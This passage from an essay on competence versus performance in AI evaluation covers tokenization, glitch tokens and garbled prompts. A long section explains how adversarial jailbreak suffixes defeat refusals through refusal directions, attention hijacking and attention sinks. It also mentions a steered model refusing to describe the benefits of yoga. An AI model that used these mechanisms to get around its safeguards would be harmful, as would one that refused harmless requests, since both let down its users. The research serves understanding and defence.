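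Firestone's rules are about whether machines resemble people, not whether they have beliefs. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) restate the distinction between competence and performance without assuming that a machine knows anything. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They observe that researchers often warn against inferring competence from a language model's successes but seldom against inferring incompetence from its failures.

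### A difference that survived the rules

Firestone also describes a failure that his rules can't explain away. In one set of puzzles, a network must decide whether two simple shapes are the same or different. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks, a common design for classifying images, and all did little or no better than guessing. On one puzzle that people learn from six examples, the best network was still near chance after a million. Blurry human eyesight can't explain the gap, because people do better. People and networks also had the same two answers to choose from, and nobody had tailored the shapes to people. Firestone compares these networks to Nim, but allows that another test might still reveal the ability.

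Five years later, Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, took the same network designs and changed how they trained them. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ that makes the total error on all tasks t as small as possible:

Σₜ Lₜ(φ).

Gupta and colleagues instead looked for starting weights θ from which a small step of training on any one task would lead to a good result:

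Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)),

where α is the size of the step and ∇Lₜ(θ) is the gradient for that task. Each task used a different kind of shape, such as arrows or irregular polygons. A network therefore benefited from starting weights that captured what all the tasks had in common.

Both methods used the same pictures. With ordinary training, the networks mostly performed at chance level. With the new method, a network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect on the kinds of shape it had trained on. When the researchers held back one kind of shape and tested the network on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven of the ten kinds. The method helps a little by training the network on a few labelled examples before each test. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, had already found that some pretrained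 transformers, a different network design, were nearly perfect on unfamiliar pictures.

Gupta and colleagues trained new networks, with different weights, so these results don't show that the nine original networks already had the capacity. The original networks probably did lack it, but their design didn't prevent them from acquiring it. A claim that a machine "can't" do something should therefore specify whether it is about one set of weights or every network of that design.

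### Hearing words in noise

People's abilities are easy to underestimate too. Some distorted recordings sound like noise to people, but a speech-recognition program transcribes them as commands. In an earlier study, nobody managed to write down the hidden words, and the researchers called the recordings unintelligible to humans. Lepori and Firestone (2022), in *Can You Hear Me Now?*, suspected that transcription was too hard a test. They made similar recordings of well-known phrases and simple sums, and confirmed that people couldn't transcribe them. They recruited 100 other people for each of five experiments with easier tasks.

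| What people had to do | Correct | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the words after one play | 0.6% | about 0% |
| Write down the words after as many plays as they liked | 0% | about 0% |
| Pick the speech from a recording and the same recording reversed | 70.6% | 50% |
| Decide whether a single recording is speech | 62.2% | 50% |
| Choose the missing last word of a phrase | 67.6% | 50% |
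| Choose the last word, seeing the options only after a single play | 69.8% | 50% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum | 64.6% | 50% |

The sums are the most demanding of the easier tasks, because mishearing a word of "six minus two" will probably lead to the wrong answer. Someone who caught only "minus" might still do better than chance by favouring small answers. Lepori and Firestone therefore looked separately at the sums where this strategy would pick the wrong option, and people got 67.8% of those right.

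We can estimate roughly how much people understood by supposing that they either worked out the answer or guessed. If they worked out a share k of the sums and guessed the rest, the share they got right is

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1.

With a = 0.646, k is about 0.29. On this estimate people understood fewer than a third of the sums, but still many more than transcription had suggested. The phrases with missing words may overstate what people can hear, since the researchers chose the 20 that people had most often recognized as speech. Some other attacks use ultrasound, which people cannot hear at all. But for recordings like these, people's failure to write down the words was poor evidence that they heard no meaning in them.

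### The same text as different tokens

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tokenization, the wording of a request and limits on the output among the conditions that can affect a language model's performance. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary allows many other splits, so researchers can test the effect of tokenization by changing the split. The word " cat", for example, could reach the model as one token or as a space and three letters.

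In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models text cut in ways their tokenizers would never produce. With random cuts, the models kept 93.4%, 87.7% and 73.1% of their normal scores, averaged over 20 sets of test questions. Some unusual cuts improved scores. The tokenizer of Llama 3.1 8B groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". Grouping them from the right, as in 1,000,000, raised the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting words into single letters raised its accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. The weights did not change, so the model had been better at arithmetic than its ordinary scores indicated.

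Tang and colleagues used this flexibility to repair glitch tokens, in a study from October 2026. Their method, GlitchPatch, starts by finding the ways to spell a glitch token's text with tokens that work normally. It ranks them by how reliable the pieces are, tries up to eight in full requests, and scores each replacement on 12 test prompts:

U = F/12 − 2R/P − 0.02A/8.

P is the number of prompts that the model passed with the original glitch token, F is the number it newly passes, R is the number it newly fails, and A is the number of tokens added. Suppose the model passed four prompts with the glitch token, and passes those four and six more when three ordinary tokens replace it. The score is 6/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 2/8 = 0.495, well above the required minimum of 0.05. If the best replacement also passes a few further checks, it goes into a table. When somebody later types the text, the software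 replaces the glitch token with the listed tokens before the input reaches the model, without changing the text or the weights. With this swap, the model gave a relevant answer when asked about "fortawesome".

Across ten models, this repaired an average of 85.10% of glitch tokens. The researchers tested the repairs on prompts they hadn't used to choose them, so luck in choosing them can't explain much of the success. The repairs also helped with tasks the method hadn't selected for. In five models, average accuracy at answering questions about named things, copying sentences and completing code rose from 45.2% to 67.8% on text containing glitch tokens.

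The 85.10% figure uses a broad definition of a glitch token that includes failures at spelling and counting, so it isn't comparable with results from stricter definitions. But Tang and colleagues still repaired 82.24% on average when they counted only tokens that a model failed to repeat, so the repairs don't depend mainly on the easier cases.

Whether this kind of failure is one of performance depends on which capacity we mean. A model that repeats a string when given it as ordinary tokens can evidently copy text. But it never learned what the glitch token stands for, and in that respect it is like the English speaker who hears Mandarin. Someone who can copy any sentence in her own alphabet may be unable to copy a word in a script she can't read, because lacking one piece of knowledge keeps her from showing an ability she has.

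The repairs also show how uneven the ability is. In three models, undoing the last merge that created each glitch token repaired only 38% to 44% of them, and splitting the text into single characters or bytes repaired at most 54%. A person who can copy a word can usually do so however we divide its letters. If we explained each unsuccessful split as a new obstacle for the model, we could excuse any failure the same way.

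### When a performance failure becomes an excuse

If someone claims that a hidden constraint kept a system from showing a capacity, it is reasonable to ask for evidence of the constraint other than the failure it is supposed to excuse. Without such evidence, anyone can credit a system with a capacity and blame each failure on a hidden constraint. They could insist, for example, that a network can recognize pandas but something stopped it from giving the right label this time. This is as empty as explaining everything a man does by adjusting the beliefs we attribute to him to fit his supposed wishes.

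Glitch tokens pass this test. Researchers can identify many under-trained tokens from the model's weights, or from how often the tokens appear in the training text, before they ask the model to repeat anything. They can then change the tokens to remove the suspected obstacle and see whether the ability returns. Babies' clumsiness passes too, since we can observe it in tasks that have nothing to do with gravity.

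Researchers can also vary how much a test demands while keeping the underlying question the same. To find out whether a model is sensitive to grammar, they can ask it which is better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or they can compare the probabilities it gives the two sentences without asking it anything. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests treating such probabilities as the model's competence and its answers as its performance, while acknowledging that researchers dispute whether the distinction is useful for AI. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that more demanding tests gave lower scores in four areas, including grammar and reasoning by analogy, and that the gap was widest for models with fewer weights and less training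 data. This pattern supports the idea that a test's demands can hide a capacity, because an explanation invented to excuse a single failure would not predict it.

Language models did well on puzzles that ask how one string of letters should change by analogy with another, but their scores fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet forces a model to count positions, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. This explanation can be checked, because researchers can test counting separately.

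Millière and Rathkopf think the most direct way to find a constraint is to look inside the model. In small networks trained on a kind of clock arithmetic, researchers found that a general method for solving the sums had already formed while memorized answers were still interfering with it. Larger models may have similar conflicts. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Object or Relation?*, studied models that often match pictures by their objects when the task is to match them by an abstract relation. They found two competing circuits, an early one that groups pictures by their visible features and a later one that groups them by the relation. A model might therefore have the right circuit and still make a wrong match because the other circuit prevails.

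A test that removes a constraint must not also give away the answer. In the experiment with missing words, seeing "medicine" among the options might have helped people hear "laughter is the best" in the noise. So Lepori and Firestone also looked at people who saw the options only after playing the audio once.

Millière and Rathkopf add that a failure counts as one of performance only if its cause lies outside the parts and operations that explain the system's normal successes. A glitch token's embedding meets this condition because the model doesn't use it when processing other text. Faint patterns in photographs often fail the condition, because Ilyas and colleagues found that networks also rely on such patterns to label normal pictures correctly. When such a pattern makes a network label a panda a "gibbon", the error comes from the same ability that the defender wants to credit.

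## Adversarial suffixes and what they do inside a model

An adversarial suffix is a string added to the end of a request that makes a model do something it can do but normally refuses to do, whereas a glitch token makes a model fail at something simple. An automatic search produces these suffixes, which are often gibberish. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that suffixes found on one model could also work on another. Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* reported that suffixes found on open models also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, and that the developers had since updated all three to resist them.

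Suffixes made for one model now rarely work on the large companies' models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested suffixes made for a small Qwen model on seven other models. They worked about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, at most 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tests measured whether AI agents would obey instructions planted by an attacker, so these figures don't directly measure how often a suffix overcomes a refusal.

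How well tailoring a suffix to a particular model works depends heavily on the model. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that the same kind of search succeeded 41% of the time on Mistral-7B, 6.7% on Qwen2.5-7B and never on Llama-3.1-8B. A suffix in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) did get some harmful answers from the Llama model, so it isn't immune.

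### The refusal direction

As a model processes a request, each layer updates the list of numbers at every position. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the part of these lists that governs refusal. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, recorded the list at a position just after the request, and subtracted one average from the other:

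r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests).

The result, r, is the refusal direction. To measure how strongly it is present in any other list x, we multiply the matching numbers, add up the products and divide by the length of r:

s = (x · r) / ‖r‖.

If each list had only two numbers and r were (3, 4), its length would be 5. The list (2, 6) would have a strength of (2×3 + 6×4)/5 = 6, and the list (4, −3) would have a strength of (4×3 − 3×4)/5 = 0.

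A direction that differs between harmful and harmless requests might accompany refusal without causing it. Researchers test this with a causal intervention, in which they change one part of the model's activity, keep the input the same, and see whether the behaviour changes. Arditi and colleagues did this in 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Erasing the refusal direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One refused to list the health benefits of yoga, replying that yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

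They then tested an adversarial suffix on a small model, Qwen 1.8B Chat. The refusal direction was strong when the model received a harmful request, and it stayed strong when they added a random string of the same length. When they added the adversarial suffix instead, it fell to about the level of a harmless request. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the drop, but they tested only one suffix on one model. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) later reported a similar pattern in several models. The most successful suffixes weakened the refusal direction much more than the least successful ones, which may help explain why some carry over better than others.

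### How a suffix crowds out the request

A suffix can influence later parts of the text only through attention, which lets one position use information from earlier ones. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head scores every available position and turns the scores into weights with the same formula that turns a model's final scores into probabilities, so each weight is proportional to e raised to the position's score. The head combines information from those positions in proportion to their weights. Because the weights add up to 1, increasing the attention to one part of the text reduces the attention to the rest.

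Suppose a request has 10 tokens, the suffix has 20, and an attention head gives each token of the request a score of 2. If each suffix token scores 0, the request gets 79% of the attention (10e²/(10e² + 20)). If each suffix token scores 3, the request gets 16%, even though its scores haven't changed.

Arditi and colleagues saw such a shift in the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attend to the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was added, they attended mainly to the suffix and contributed much less to the refusal direction.

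Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the same kind of shift in four models, using 100 harmful requests. They divided the attention a request received with a suffix by the attention it received without one. In Gemma 2 9B, the median ratio was about 0.8 at the start of the search for a suffix and about 0.3 at the end. Attention to the request also fell in other jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's refusals), including some written in ordinary sentences rather than gibberish.

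Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran the most detailed tests, in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They took 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2 2B and blocked different parts of the later text from using information from the suffix. Nearly every attack failed when they did this to the few formatting tokens between the user's message and the reply. Blocking other parts only occasionally made an attack fail.

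They also ran the reverse test, pairing failed attacks with successful ones for the same request. They copied what attention had added at the formatting tokens from the successful case into the failed one, and the model then complied in most of the 300 pairs. The route through the formatting tokens therefore seems necessary for a suffix to work, and usually sufficient.

The suffix must do more than get the model to start with a word of agreement and continue from there. When Ben-Tov and colleagues supplied the agreement themselves, blocking the route through the formatting tokens still made more than 60% of the attacks fail for most suffixes.

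To compare the influence of different parts of the prompt, they calculated a dominance score at the last formatting token. If one part contributes y to what attention adds there, and all the parts together contribute Y, its dominance is

D = (y · Y) / ‖Y‖².

The dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (9, 2) and the request contributes (1, −2), the total is (10, 0). The suffix then has a score of 90/100, or 0.9, and the request has a score of 0.1.

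Adversarial suffixes were over 1.5 times as dominant as the other additions tested, which included random text, historical facts and handwritten instructions to cooperate. In successful attacks, the request itself contributed very little.

Ben-Tov and colleagues then weakened the strongest 1% of the connections from the user's text to the formatting tokens. This made the attacks much less successful but barely affected the models' scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

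| Model | Attacks that succeeded | After damping | MMLU score | After damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.0% | 9.3% | 56.7% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60.0% | 16.3% | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 60.0% | 23.7% | 67.3% | 66.7% |

The starting figures are presumably identical because of how the researchers chose the attacks. The attacks that still succeeded may have worked through another mechanism, or the damping may have been too weak to stop them.

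### Attention sinks

Attention sinks may help explain why a string of gibberish attracts so much attention. These are tokens that receive a disproportionate share of attention from later tokens. The first token of a text is usually a sink, and punctuation marks and formatting tokens often are too. A common explanation is that an attention head's weights must add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when nothing earlier in the text is relevant.

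Sinks are a normal part of how language models work, and *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as crucial for fluency. Models often fail when someone asks them to repeat one word many times. The paper attributes this to long repetitions disrupting the circuit that produces the sinks.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports that the tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. When the researchers weakened the influence of these sinks, the success of attacks fell by up to 84%, though the typical reduction may be much smaller. They traced the effect to small changes that the sinks cause along the refusal direction. These changes add up over many layers and suppress that direction.

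If this is right, a suffix can attract attention without meaning anything, as a comma can. Some suffixes might also carry meaning, but the sink explanation doesn't depend on it.

### Rival explanations or one process?

These accounts mostly describe successive steps in one process. Tokens in the suffix act as attention sinks, drawing attention away from the request. The formatting tokens then carry information mainly from the suffix, the refusal direction weakens, and the model becomes less likely to begin a refusal. Arditi and colleagues had already linked the shift in attention to the weaker refusal direction in the one example they studied.

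The accounts differ about what the suffix contributes. If it only crowds out the request, the model fails to refuse because a signal it needs never arrives, and any text that took as much attention should work equally well. If the suffix also pushes against the refusal direction, its content matters too. Crowding out is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that dominance varied widely among failed attacks and correlated only moderately (0.55) with the share of requests a suffix worked on.

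*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) found signs of both crowding out and pushing in two Llama models. The researchers measured how much the original request and the added text each contributed to two groups of attention heads: those that attacks suppress and those that stay active. During successful attacks, the request contributed little to either group, while the added text pushed the suppressed heads down by about 1.5 standard deviations and the active ones up by about the same amount. The sample mixed suffixes with other jailbreaks, so the balance between the two effects may differ for suffixes alone.

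They also tested whether the suppressed heads matter. When they weakened just eight of them, Llama 3 8B complied with 95% of a set of requests that it otherwise refused. When they weakened 21 heads chosen at random, the model complied only 4% of the time. Yin and colleagues note that real attacks may work in other ways too.

### Is there really a single refusal direction?

Several studies suggest that refusal involves more than one direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients instead of averages to search for directions, and found regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction governs refusal. They also showed that two perpendicular directions need not be independent, because erasing one can change the other in later layers. They still found several directions that met a stricter test of independence,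 which requires that changing one direction leave the other unaffected.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that models decline, for reasons ranging from hate speech to missing information. Each set gave a different direction, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them made the three tested models refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. Some led to moral objections, for example, and another led to short expressions of confusion. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

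A single direction can therefore control refusal even if the mechanism behind it has many parts. But this doesn't work in every model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Erasing the most effective direction overturned only 4% of its refusals. Erasing another stopped it from refusing in 88% of cases, but only by making its output incoherent.

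If other reasoning models resemble this one, an explanation of suffixes that relies on a single refusal direction won't apply to them. The crowding-out account might still apply, because dominance scores don't depend on any particular direction controlling refusal. But Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this account only on models with at most 8 billion weights.

### Was the model persuaded?

Someone who sees a chatbot refuse a request, then grant it with a suffix attached, might say that the suffix persuaded it. This could mean that the model now believes the request is harmless, or that it still believes the request is harmful but now wants to help. Finding a mechanism doesn't by itself rule out either reading, since persuading a person also changes what happens in her brain. We need to know whether the change inside the model resembles a change of belief or of goals.

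If the refusal direction represents harm, suppressing it might amount to changing a belief. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or have no simple meaning. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models also have a distinct harmfulness direction. The researchers gave models harmless requests, then asked whether each request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

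They concluded that the refusal direction mostly produces the words of a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm. Their test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence that the judgement stayed the same. "No" can also begin a refusal, so the refusal direction might produce it whatever the model's judgement.

Internal signs that a request is harmful can survive an attack, which is better evidence against a change of belief. The model's computation at each token can use only that token and earlier ones, so a suffix can't alter anything computed at the request's own tokens. Yin and colleagues found that some of the signal also reaches the end of the prompt. During successful attacks, refusal-related activity in the middle layers kept 56% of its usual strength in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Their detector, which uses such internal activity,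 scored 0.976 out of 1 on one collection of attacks with Gemma 2B, compared with 0.270 for the model's own refusals.

The detector shows that the model still contains information about the request's harmfulness, but not that the model believes the request is harmful. On the representationalist view, a stored representation counts as a belief because it guides inference and action, and this one doesn't stop the model from complying during a successful attack. Still, the presence of this information is hard to reconcile with the idea that the suffix convinced the model that the request was harmless.

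The word "persuasion" may fit some other jailbreaks better. *HARC* (2026) compared three kinds. A role-playing prompt suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. PAIR, in which an automated attacker keeps rewriting the request, reversed the harm signal, as we would expect if the new wording made the request seem harmless. A method that disguises requests as computer code suppressed both signals.

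The idea that the suffix instead changes the model's goals would need to predict something besides the compliance it was meant to explain, and in one case it predicts the wrong thing. If the suffix made the model want to help with the harmful request, the model would answer that request. But when *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* tried a suffix on two Qwen models, the models gave cooperative answers about unrelated topics, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips.

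The crowding-out and sink accounts suggest that the model was distracted. When a prediction about a person fails, Dennett's predictor might first suppose that the person didn't hear the question, and this kind of explanation fits the Qwen models well. But when a suffix works as intended, the model gives a detailed answer to the request it supposedly missed. It can do this because each new word of the reply can draw on the request directly, even if the formatting tokens carry little information from the request when the reply begins. In the jailbreaks that *HARC* examined, the signs of harm also returned while the model was answering, too late to prevent the answer.

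## Whether optimized gibberish means anything to the model

A suffix can distract a model without conveying any information. But some strings that look equally meaningless lead a model to explain how stars form or to count the arms on some starfish, and distraction alone could hardly produce such specific responses. Such a string may be a message that the model can read although people can't, or it may be interference that changes the model's output without conveying information, much as a loud bang can make someone spill her coffee.

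We can explain a model's response to a garbled string by beliefs and goals only if the model understands the string as a message. If it reads the string as a request for two ways to aerate soil, we can say that it believes the user wants this and that it wants to help. These attributions predict its answer and much else, such as what it will do if the user then asks for a third way. If the string merely interferes with the model's processing, the model has understood nothing, and we need an explanation from the design stance.

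### Telling a message from interference

Someone who understands "The dog chased the postman" would draw the same conclusions from a paraphrase, such as "The hound ran after the mailman." If we swap "dog" and "postman", she will conclude that the dog was running away. If we delete "the postman", she will no longer know whom the dog chased, but she will keep the rest of the information. She can use the sentence for tasks its writer never thought of, such as guessing why the mail is late, and she can restate it in her own words.

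Researchers can run the same tests on a garbled string. If the string is a message, replacing or deleting a token should change the output in a way that fits the token's meaning, whereas if it is interference, the effects should have little to do with meaning. Ordinary prompts need the same tests for comparison, because models can also be sensitive to the exact wording of plain English. A string's success on several models is little evidence by itself that it is a message, since adversarial images also transfer between networks that rely on the same faint patterns.

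### The supposed vocabulary of DALL-E 2

Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, argued that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 had developed words of its own. They asked it for a picture of two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, and the picture contained gibberish text. When they used pieces of this text as new prompts, "Vicootes" produced vegetables and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. They then wrote a prompt that put the word "eating" between the bird phrase and a longer phrase that seemed to mean bugs, and some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs. They acknowledged that the bug phrase worked only about half the time and that reliable phrases were hard to find.

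The research analyst Benjamin Hilton replied that a real word should keep its meaning in more complex captions. According to HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language*, adding "3D render" to the bug phrase gave him sea-related things instead of bugs, and asking for cartoons gave him grandmothers. He conceded that the bird phrase gave birds every time. Daras answered that the vocabulary was robust in easy captions but not in hard ones, and that an adversarial input doesn't need to work every time. This is a good reason to worry about security, but in making the argument Daras gave up much of the claim that the phrases are words. The Conversation also pointed out that DALL-E 2 has no way to indicate that it doesn't understand a caption. It always draws something, so a picture is weak evidence of understanding.

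Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, suggested a simpler explanation for why prompts containing "Apoploe" produce images of birds. The word combines the first letters of Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of two bird families. The tokenizer splits all three words into pieces, so "Apoploe" may share tokens with the real names.

Millière also built words from such pieces. "Uccoisegeljaros", made from the Italian, French, German and Spanish words for birds, produced birds in DALL-E 2, as did two other arrangements of similar pieces. "Farpapmaripterling", made from words for butterfly, produced butterflies in DALL-E 2 but mushrooms in DALL-E mini, a different program with a similar name. Some of these words also worked in English sentences. An invented place name, "Woldenbüchel", produced what looked like a German or Austrian village, which is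 probably what many people would picture too. These strings seem to be messages in a modest sense. The program responds to familiar parts of words, as a reader might when guessing an unfamiliar word from its roots, so we don't need to suppose it has a private language.

### Ordinary prompts and their garbled twins

For language models, researchers can measure how closely a garbled prompt imitates an ordinary one. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, collected 100 answers that a model gave to an ordinary prompt p\*, and had a program look for another prompt p that made the same answers likely. They scored the result by

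D = average of [log P(answer | p\*) − log P(answer | p)],

which is close to zero when the two prompts have the same effect. They called the garbled results "evil twins".

One ordinary prompt was "Describe the star formation process." Its twin contained "of stars" and "efect" among scraps of other words, and scored 4.4. With natural logarithms, that means a typical answer was about 81 times less probable after the twin than after the original (e^4.4 ≈ 81). The researchers also showed GPT-4 the answers and asked it to guess the prompt. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", scored 16.3, which means a typical answer was about 12 million times less probable after the guess than after the original. In the main experiment, with 100 prompts for Vicuna 7B, one version of the search beat GPT-4's guesses 92% of the time.

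A sensible paraphrase therefore scored far worse than gibberish, but the gibberish didn't necessarily express the request better. A prompt scores well when it leads the model to reproduce the exact wording of the answers, and two people who understand the same question may word their answers very differently. Some of what the twin adds may push the model towards particular phrases.

The twins are also partly readable. One that replaced "Name two ways to aerate soil" contains "aerate soil", "ways" and "két", which is Hungarian for "two". Another, for a question about problems that could arise from using AI, contains "problem", "To use", "AI" and "vil", which is Danish for "will". A reader who knew enough languages could guess much of either request.

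This may explain why the twins also worked on other models. The researchers gave the 100 twins made for Vicuna 7B to a range of models, and GPT-4 judged whether the responses answered the original prompts. Vicuna 7B's responses got the top rating for 71 twins, Gemini Pro's for 75, GPT-4's for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku's for 36. Gemini Pro's slightly higher score would be surprising if the twins worked mainly because of quirks in Vicuna's weights.

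Other results fit less well with the idea that the twins carry a message. Replacing one token with a marker for "unknown" generally affected the twins more than ordinary prompts, even though many of the twins' tokens look meaningless. Shuffling the tokens affected the twins less than the originals in the Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma models, more in Mistral, and about equally in Vicuna.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) found that simple classifiers could tell twins from ordinary prompts using a small part of the model's internal activity, although both kinds of prompt led to similar outputs. Switching off the features that best distinguished the two generally disrupted ordinary prompts about as much as twins. The twins therefore don't seem to depend on those features more than ordinary prompts do, as they might if the model processed them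 in a separate way.

### Which tokens do the work

In *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024), Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues edited garbled prompts token by token. Their main experiment used 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made the model Pythia 6.9B continue with a particular piece of text. They repeated the main tests on five other models and got similar results.

The researchers could shorten 73.2% of the prompts without changing the continuation, by an average of 2.6 tokens. They could almost never remove the last token, which usually led naturally into the continuation, as when a prompt ended in "they" and the model continued "attack the body's own tissues." They then tried replacing each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens were fillers, which they could swap for hundreds of unrelated tokens but couldn't delete. Others were keywords with only a few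 substitutes, often related in meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland" or "Iran" for "Tehran".

Some replacements also changed the output in a way that made sense. When "Toronto" replaced "Phoenix" in one garbled prompt, "the largest city in Arizona" became "the largest city in Canada". We would expect this of a message, but the general tendency was weak. In the roughly 3% of cases where exactly one word of the output changed, the replacement token was closer in meaning to the new word than to the old one 59% of the time, compared with 48% for the token it replaced.

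Shuffling the garbled prompts' tokens reduced the average overlap with the original continuation to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.06 if the last token stayed in place. Ordinary prompts scored 0.02 and 0.03 under the same conditions, so when success means reproducing the same words, this test can't show whether a prompt carries a message or merely interferes with the model. Ordinary prompts could also lose 61% of their tokens on average without changing the continuation. Rakotonirina and colleagues concluded that garbled prompts work by the same principles as normal text, and that models may rely on a simplified version of language in which many words have no specific role.

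### Garbled facts that models can use

A prompt might produce one fixed continuation without meaning anything to the model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, ran a better test by garbling information and asking questions about it in plain English. They used facts about invented companies and people, which no model could have memorized, and 100 fairly easy arithmetic problems. In one problem, Carly collects seven starfish with five arms each and one seastar with fourteen. The garbled version keeps most of these words and all the numbers, but scatters them among bits of code and unrelated words such as "algebra" and "dinner".

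The researchers made the strings with two small models and tested them on five others. For comparison, they shuffled the words of the original text and inserted extra characters.

| What the models received | Invented facts, average of five models | Arithmetic, average of five models | Arithmetic, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 98% | 88% | 95% |
| Garbled text | 80% | 54% | 53% |
| Shuffled words with extra characters | 54% | 27% | 25% |

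To solve Carly's problem, a model has to work out which number belongs to which animal, then multiply and add, so answering "seven" or "fourteen" isn't enough. The models could do this far more often with the garbled text than with the shuffled words, which contain all the same keywords. The search must therefore have preserved or added something about how the words fit together. This is the best evidence that gibberish can carry a message, because these five models played no part in making the strings and nobody chose the strings for their success on these questions.

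When asked to translate the strings into natural language, models reproduced the original exactly for 56% of the facts and 66% of the arithmetic problems. The search had selected strings that models could turn back into the original, so these rates are less impressive than they sound. The question-answering results don't have this problem.

Garbled text was also useful in training. Duan and colleagues trained three models on about 1,000 instructions paired with good answers, and trained copies of those models on the same answers paired with garbled versions of the instructions. On a collection of standard tests, the largest model averaged 76.0% after training on the original instructions and 74.8% after training on the garbled ones. It averaged 62.7% after training with random tokens in place of the instructions, and 63.1% after training with no instructions.

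The model seems to get the meaning mostly from ordinary words that the garbled text shares with the original. Those words generally affected the model more than the other tokens did, and excluding them from the search made the results much worse. The model's internal representation of a garbled text also moved closer to that of the original once the model had read the question, much as knowing the topic helps people make out words on a bad telephone line. The model is still reading the text, but these results give little support to the idea of a language that only models understand.

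### Replies from 2026

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that the gibberish comes from the way researchers pose the problem. A search usually looks for the prompt q that makes a chosen answer a most probable, and ignores how probable q is as a piece of text. By Bayes' rule, the prompt that most likely led to the answer depends on both:

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) · P(q).

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 strings of ten tokens, and hardly any are readable. A search that ignores P(q) will therefore tend to find gibberish, even if readable prompts would work nearly as well. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues took P(q) into account, they got much more fluent questions, though these made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did.

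Their argument undermines the idea that models prefer gibberish, but it doesn't settle whether a particular string is a message. One of their comparisons hints at interference, because strings found by the search that ignored P(q) often made the answer much more probable than the real question did. Cherepanova and Zou (2024) report a similar effect in *Talking Nonsense*. A string that only restated the question shouldn't do this, although one that hinted at the answer could.

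*Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) compared gibberish instructions with readable ones unrelated to the task. On a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% with gibberish instructions, 54.4% with irrelevant readable ones and 41.1% with the best standard prompt. Since the gibberish improved accuracy without containing anything about science, its effect looks more like interference, though it did include a little English about the answer format.

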